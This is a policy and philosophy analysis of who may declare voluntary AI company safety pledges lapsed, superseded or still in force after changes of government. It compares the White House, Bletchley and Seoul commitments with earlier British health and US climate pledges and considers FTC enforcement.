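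The two handovers also differed from each other, and from the ones that matter for AI. Cameron stayed on as prime minister in 2015, so a hostile successor cannot explain the Deal's decline. It had lost momentum before the election, its critics had published damaging evidence, and ministers had moved on to childhood obesity. Trump in 2017 was openly hostile to the policy that the climate pledge supported, which gave companies, cities and states a reason to restate their position in public, and some climate promises outlasted his administration. With only two cases, the difference could be chance, but it counts against assuming that a pledge is safest when the new government likes it.

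## Who may declare a pledge lapsed, superseded or still in force

Nobody formally ended the Responsibility Deal, and no official ruled on whether the American climate signatories still owed anything after 2017. The AI pledges have the same gap, because they contain no rule on who may declare them over. The table compares the pledges after each change of government, except for the White House accord of 2026, because the president who brokered it is still in office.

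| Pledge | Did the new government speak? | Did the companies speak? | Stated end | Standing agency | Successor text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | No known statement | Three affirmed them before the handover and Anthropic after it; most were vague or silent | When regulations cover substantially the same issues | None | State laws on some subjects; the 2026 accord overlaps little |
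| Bletchley testing statement | Britain continued the testing and called it voluntary | Google and others kept sharing models | None | UK AISI | None; a testing power is before Parliament |
| Seoul commitments | Britain expected all signatories to comply; South Korea was silent | Google and Anthropic affirmed them | None, only a deadline for frameworks | UK AISI | None in Britain; a partial one in South Korea |
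| US testing agreements | Yes, it renegotiated them | Anthropic and OpenAI accepted new terms | Not published | CAISI | Updated memoranda |
| Responsibility Deal | It expected partners to continue but stopped asking for reports | Trade bodies defended it; most partners were silent | Dates for some pledges | Department of Health, until 2016 | A sugar tax, for part of it |
| US climate pledge | Silent on the pledge; it left the Paris Agreement | Many businesses reaffirmed the Paris goals | Dates for many company targets | None | None |

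No new government in the six cases told the companies they were free to stop, and no AI company appears to have publicly withdrawn from its pledge. Whether a pledge still stands therefore depends on who has the authority to decide. That authority could arguably lie with the government of the day, the company, the text of the pledge or the public.

### The government of the day

The case for letting the government decide rests on the ordinary rules of promising. If Maya promises to drive Tom to the airport, Tom can release her from the promise. Her sister can't, and Maya can't release herself because she would rather go swimming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote that a promisee has "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over the matter. It also covers the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who made the same power part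 of his principle of fidelity, under which someone who has given the right kind of assurance must do as promised unless the promisee consents to their not doing it.

American officials described the White House commitments as promises to the administration. If they were right, the White House, as the recipient of those promises, can release the companies from them.

International lawyers have long distinguished a state from its government. The American jurist John Bassett Moore wrote that "though the government changes, the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired". That distinction could also answer the objection that the companies made their promises to Biden's administration, not Trump's.

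William Howard Taft, then US chief justice, arbitrated *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923, Reports of International Arbitral Awards) and quoted Moore in his decision. Federico Tinoco had seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and left in 1919. The restored government annulled his contracts, and Britain brought claims for an oil company and a bank. Taft accepted that Tinoco's government could bind the state, although the British claims largely failed on other grounds.

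That dispute concerned a state's own obligations, whereas the AI pledges concern obligations owed to a state, for which the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *The Sapphire* is a better precedent. Emperor Napoleon III of France sued in an American court as owner of the *Euryale*, a ship damaged in a collision, and won $15,000. He lost his throne in the summer of 1870, while the other side's appeal was pending. The Supreme Court held that the suit had not ended with his reign, because he had represented a national sovereignty that continued without him.

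If the same rule applies to pledges, Trump's administration inherited whatever claim Biden's had on the companies. The promise would then have survived the change of president, and Trump would have gained the power to end it. The alternative, that the companies made their promise to Biden personally, is hard to accept because only he could release them, even in retirement.

An election is also an easy case for this rule. *Room for State Continuity in International Law* discusses the work of the legal scholar James Crawford, who distinguished a state that continues "despite sometimes drastic changes in its government" from one that another state has replaced. His analysis helped Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania claim in the 1990s that they were the same states the Soviet Union had occupied in 1940.

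The rule that a state's obligations survive a change of government is only a loose analogy for AI pledges. The commissioner who decided *Garrison v. Venezuela*, in the Reports of International Arbitral Awards, wrote that "The state remains, although the governments may change". But he noted that lawyers had applied the rule mainly to treaties, wrongs and public debts, and had seldom extended it to private contracts. A voluntary pledge resembles a treaty even less than a private contract does. The rule would also apply only if the companies had promised the state something, which is disputed.

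A pledge to a government stays in force until the government uses its power to release the company. Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that people give up a right by some "voluntary and sufficient" sign, which may be an action as well as words. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order did not release the companies, although one of them might argue that the action was such a sign. He was giving instructions to officials and did not mention the companies' promises.

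Silence is weaker evidence than revocation that a pledge has ended. It can amount to consent when the promisee knows about a breach, has a reason to object and lets it pass for years. But officials had no regular source of information about what the companies were doing on most of the eight commitments, so their silence is poor evidence that they consented to a breach.

Governments that wanted to change the terms of a pledge did so openly, as when the British health department waived a year's reports and CAISI renegotiated the testing agreements. Trump's officials could release the companies from the 2023 commitments with a one-sentence statement, so the lack of one is a reason not to assume that they have.

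Some philosophers doubt that promisees can always release the promisor. Pruss (2015), in *Promises without release*, imagines a manager who promises to fire an employee if the employee is inexcusably late again to a meeting with upper management. The promise would be pointless if the employee could release the manager from it after being late again, so either it was never a promise or some promisees cannot release the promisor.

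A safety pledge could work like this if it was meant partly to protect people when officials lost interest in safety. The 2023 texts contain little sign of that purpose, since both sides expected regulation to take over.

The government's claim is also hard to apply when a company has made promises to several audiences. Two governments brokered the Seoul commitments, and nobody has established whether one could release the companies if the other objected. In 2017 Trump could have told the climate signatories that their promises to Obama no longer applied. But they had also published emissions targets for investors and customers, and he could not have waived those on behalf of the investors and customers.

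### The company

A signatory might reply that it received nothing in return, that everyone called the pledge voluntary, and that it may stop when it likes. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, offers the best philosophical support for this position by distinguishing promises from what he calls commitments. The AI companies also used the word "commitments", but not in his sense.

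Molina distinguishes promises from commitments by who can end them. Only the promisee can release someone from a promise, but a person who makes a commitment can also end it herself. For example, someone who joins a political party owes it loyalty, and her colleagues may fairly blame her if she plots with its opponents. But she can end that obligation by resigning, without the party's permission.

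Molina's account fits a pledge that a company made without payment or compulsion. On this account, a commitment is a real obligation until its maker gives it up. A party member who passes campaign plans to the other side on Monday and resigns on Wednesday has still betrayed the party. The account also answers an old worry about promises that their makers can cancel. Hobbes thought that nobody could be bound to himself, because "he that can bind, can release", and a company that can cancel its pledge at any time might seem equally unbound.

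The example works only because she has to tell the party that she is leaving. Molina's commitments end when their makers tell the other side they have decided to end them, and the company's argument depends on the same condition. Without it, nobody could tell a company that had withdrawn from one that was breaking its word.

Adequate notice would identify the pledge, give the date the company stopped accepting it, and reach the people who heard the promise. The first seven companies made their pledges at the White House in front of the national press, so changing a line in a policy document would not be enough. Google came closer to this standard in 2025, when it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons and publicly explained why.

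Deleting a web page is not adequate notice that a company has withdrawn a pledge. Most people who heard the promise will never see the deletion, and those who do cannot tell whether the company has dropped the pledge or only edited its website. If deletion were enough, Anthropic would have withdrawn from the White House commitments in March 2025, even though one of its founders said that it still followed them. A deletion does give outsiders a good reason to ask. If the company refuses to answer, they can reasonably suspect that it has abandoned the pledge, but it still has not withdrawn.

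A company can also wrong people by withdrawing openly. Molina's example is a party member who quits during a political battle to join the other side. She no longer owes the party her loyalty, but her former colleagues may resent how she left and ask her to explain herself. A company that renounced red-teaming a week before it released its most dangerous model would deserve the same reaction.

States face a stricter rule. Under draft principles from the United Nations International Law Commission, a state that has bound itself legally by its own declaration cannot revoke it "arbitrarily". These principles do not cover companies, or pledges that create no legal obligation, but the three considerations they list are a useful check on a company's reasons for leaving:

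- **Any terms about revocation.** The White House signatories said when they intended their commitments to end, so a company that left earlier would be departing from its own stated plan. The Seoul text has no terms for leaving.
- **Reliance by those who are owed the obligation.** UK AISI hired staff and built tests on the assumption that companies would share their models. Ordinary users have relied on the pledges much less, and many have never heard of them.
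- **A fundamental change of circumstances.** A new president changes who is asking the companies to keep their word. The risks that the pledges address have grown since 2023, because the models have become much more capable.

A company could make a better case by showing that its rivals had stopped keeping the pledge and that it was losing business as a result. No signatory has yet made that case publicly. The company's view gives signatories the most freedom to leave, but none appears to have used that freedom.

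### The text

In the White House commitments, the companies tied their promise to future regulations rather than to a one-year term or Biden's presidency. If the text sets when the promise ends, no president or chief executive needs to declare whether it is still in force. People can check whether the condition has been met, and the result should be the same whoever is in office. This also protects the public from a company that wants to shorten its promise once it becomes expensive.

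The method works well when a pledge sets a deadline. Nobody needed a ruling to know when British drinks companies had to label their bottles or when the Seoul signatories had to publish their frameworks.

Letting each signatory interpret the commitments for itself works much less well with the duration clause. On one reading of the clause, all eight commitments are still in force, while on another, laws have already replaced two of them for the largest developers. Sixteen companies could reach sixteen different conclusions, and each company has an interest in the one that frees it.

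The White House would not be a neutral judge either. Trump's officials did not negotiate the clause, and his administration has created a task force to challenge state AI laws. Officials who want a court to strike down California's law are unlikely to announce that it has replaced a national pledge, whatever they think the clause means.

Commercial contracts often name someone to settle such disputes, but the AI companies and the White House named no one. Even when a contract does name someone, the dispute can end up elsewhere. In the Garrison case, two promoters contracted in 1863 with the Venezuelan consul in New York to run a steamship line. They agreed to send any "doubts, differences, difficulties, or misunderstandings" to arbitrators in Caracas, whose opinion would count as a judgment. The contract also ruled out international claims, but an international commission considered one anyway.

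If nobody has the authority to decide whether a law has superseded a pledge, it is fair to expect a company that relies on the supersession clause to explain itself. If Google thinks that California law has superseded its promise on model weights, it can say which law did so and from what date, and outsiders can compare that law with the promise. A company that first mentions the clause after someone catches it breaking the pledge deserves less trust. Courts sometimes read unclear wording in a contract against the side that drafted it, but that would help only a little here because the White House and the companies settled the wording together.

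The other AI pledges have no known end condition. On a strict reading of the Seoul text, Samsung would still owe the public a safety framework in 2060. Few people would accept that, but anyone who rejects it has to rely on something outside the text, such as a release by the promisee or notice from the company.

### The public

The pledges were meant to protect people who use AI systems or might suffer from their failures. On this view, the companies owed their promise to the public, and Biden's officials, who only arranged and witnessed it, had no power to cancel it.

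A promise normally needs someone to accept it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares a promise to a gift, which does not become yours if you turn it down. The American public never accepted the commitments in any recognisable way. But Hallie Liberto has argued that a promise can bind before its promisee accepts it, even when nobody yet knows who the promisee will be. Her account might cover someone who first used a chatbot in 2025, who had no part in the events of 2023 but can accept the promise later by learning of it and trusting it.

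The public might also accept a promise through a representative. The encyclopedia describes an argument by Albrecht that parents who promise their young child a good education can accept that promise for the child. A government could arguably do the same for its citizens. It might then also be able to release the companies from their promise, but only for the citizens' benefit, just as a parent who looks after a child's savings cannot give them away as a favour to a friend.

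A pledge might instead resemble an oath. The philosopher Kyle Fruh argues that people who swear oaths take on an obligation without owing it to any particular person. If he is right, and the companies' pledges were more like a doctor's oath than a promise from one person to another, then there is no promisee who could release the companies from them.

It is also hard to decide who could speak for the public. The elected government has the strongest claim, since voters chose it and can remove it. But American voters did not choose Trump for his views on watermarking AI content, and many people who depend on American AI systems live abroad and cannot vote in American elections. The government may also have a reason to overlook a broken pledge if it wants something from the companies, such as investment or access to their models.

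Legislators are less dependent on the companies, but they seldom take a collective position. The 63 British parliamentarians who accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments spoke only for themselves, and a vote of the whole House of Commons would carry more weight. Campaign groups and researchers can watch the companies more closely than most legislators do, but they are not elected.

A mandate matters less for complaining about a broken pledge than for releasing a company from one. Anyone to whom a company made a promise can object when the company breaks it, so PauseAI UK needed no mandate to publish its letter. But one user cannot waive a promise on behalf of all the others. If a campaign group announced that Adobe no longer had to mark AI-generated images, nobody would think Adobe was free to stop.

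If only the public can release a company from a pledge, and nobody can speak for the whole public, the pledge can hardly ever end except under its own terms. Companies would then have good reason not to make such pledges. This is the main weakness of the public's claim, and it makes it easier to accept that companies have some right to withdraw openly.

The public also has few ways to check the promises made to it. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies committed to publishing information only under the sixth commitment, on public reports. They recommend that future pledges include a way to verify them, such as having each company report after six months on what it did for each commitment. Users would then at least know when they had grounds to complain.

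### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission could require a company to defend its interpretation of a pledge, because the agency treats broken public promises as deception. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), published four days after the first White House announcement, argued that the commitments were enforceable in this way.

Executives had publicly affirmed the eight commitments at the White House, and several companies had repeated them on their own websites. The FTC can act on a promise wherever a company makes it, including in a blog post, even if the promise is to follow voluntary principles. It had brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. Vague wording would also protect a company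 less than it might in a contract dispute, because the FTC considers the overall impression on a reasonable consumer.

The article concedes that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" leave companies room to argue, and that judges have seldom tested the FTC's approach because most of its privacy cases ended in settlements. A company that sincerely meant to keep a promise in 2023 and changed its mind in 2026 did not necessarily deceive anyone when it made the promise. The FTC would normally also have to show that the claim was important to consumers. That would be easier for a promise to mark AI-generated images than for one about employees' access to model weights, which few customers think about when they choose a product.

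The FTC would decide whether a company misled consumers, which is a narrower question than whether its pledge is still in force. When Anthropic listed the White House commitments on its website in August 2025, it made a claim about its current promises, and the FTC could check whether that claim was true. The FTC has little reason to pursue a company for what it does after openly withdrawing from a pledge. But a company accused of abandoning red-teaming might argue that its pledge had already ended. The FTC or a judge might then have to interpret the duration clause, which nobody has yet had to do officially.

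The president chooses the FTC's chair, so the agency's leadership also changes with the administration. In 2023, according to a DWT article, the FTC warned that it would carefully monitor what generative AI companies said in public. The article cited statements by Lina Khan, then the chair, as a sign that the agency would probably enforce the commitments. Trump replaced Khan with Andrew Ferguson in January 2025 and dismissed the commission's two Democratic members that March. Trump's appointees have little reason to start with a pledge that Biden arranged, and the FTC does not appear to have brought a public case over the 2023 commitments.

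State attorneys general are less exposed to this problem. The president does not appoint them, and their own consumer protection laws give them almost the same power over deceptive claims. If anyone tests the commitments in court while Trump is in office, it is more likely to be a state.

### Where the four answers agree and part

The table applies the four answers to six situations.

| Situation | If the government decides | If the company decides | If the text decides | If the public decides |
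|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new president takes office and nobody mentions the pledge | In force | In force | In force | In force |
| A company quietly stops keeping it | In force but broken, unless officials knowingly accept this | In force but broken | In force but broken | In force but broken |
| A company withdraws openly and the government objects | In force | Lapsed | In force until any end condition is met | In force |
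| A company withdraws openly and the government approves | Lapsed | Lapsed | In force until any end condition is met | In force |
| The government releases every company, but one still affirms the pledge | Lapsed, unless the company makes a new promise | In force for that company | In force until any end condition is met | In force |
| A new law covers the same subject | In force until the government grants a release | In force until the company withdraws | Superseded, if the text provides for it | Superseded, if people are at least as well protected |

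Under all four answers, a change of president or prime minister does not by itself end a pledge, so a company that says its promise ended in January 2025 because Biden left office would have to reject all of them. Under all but one, a company also cannot end a pledge by quietly stopping. These two points cover what has happened to the AI pledges so far, except for the laws that may have replaced some of the White House commitments and the testing agreements that both sides renegotiated.

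The answers would produce different results if a company withdrew openly and the government approved. Suppose one of the sixteen signatories announces in March 2027, with its reasons, that it will no longer pay outsiders who find flaws in its models, and the White House congratulates it on cutting costs. No law covers this commitment, so the company could not rely on the duration clause, and nobody has consulted the people who use its models.

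"Lapsed" would still be the better description. After the announcement, a customer knows not to count on those payments. If a serious flaw went unreported in 2028, critics could fairly blame the company for withdrawing, but it would be odd to accuse it of breaking a promise it had publicly renounced a year earlier. The White House's approval would make only a modest difference, removing one possible complaint from the office that received the promise without improving the company's reasons.

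Someone who relies on the text can fairly reply that the companies told the public how long they intended to keep their promises, and that this one withdrew before the condition was met. How serious that is depends on whether "intend" expressed a plan or a promise. If it was a promise, the withdrawal broke it, and the time to hold the company to account is March 2027, when its reasons are fresh and it could still change its mind.

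If Trump released all sixteen companies, Scale AI could still repeat that it intends to follow through on its White House commitments, and people could judge it by that new statement. To stop it from following through, a government would have to outlaw something the company had promised to do, such as paying people who find flaws.
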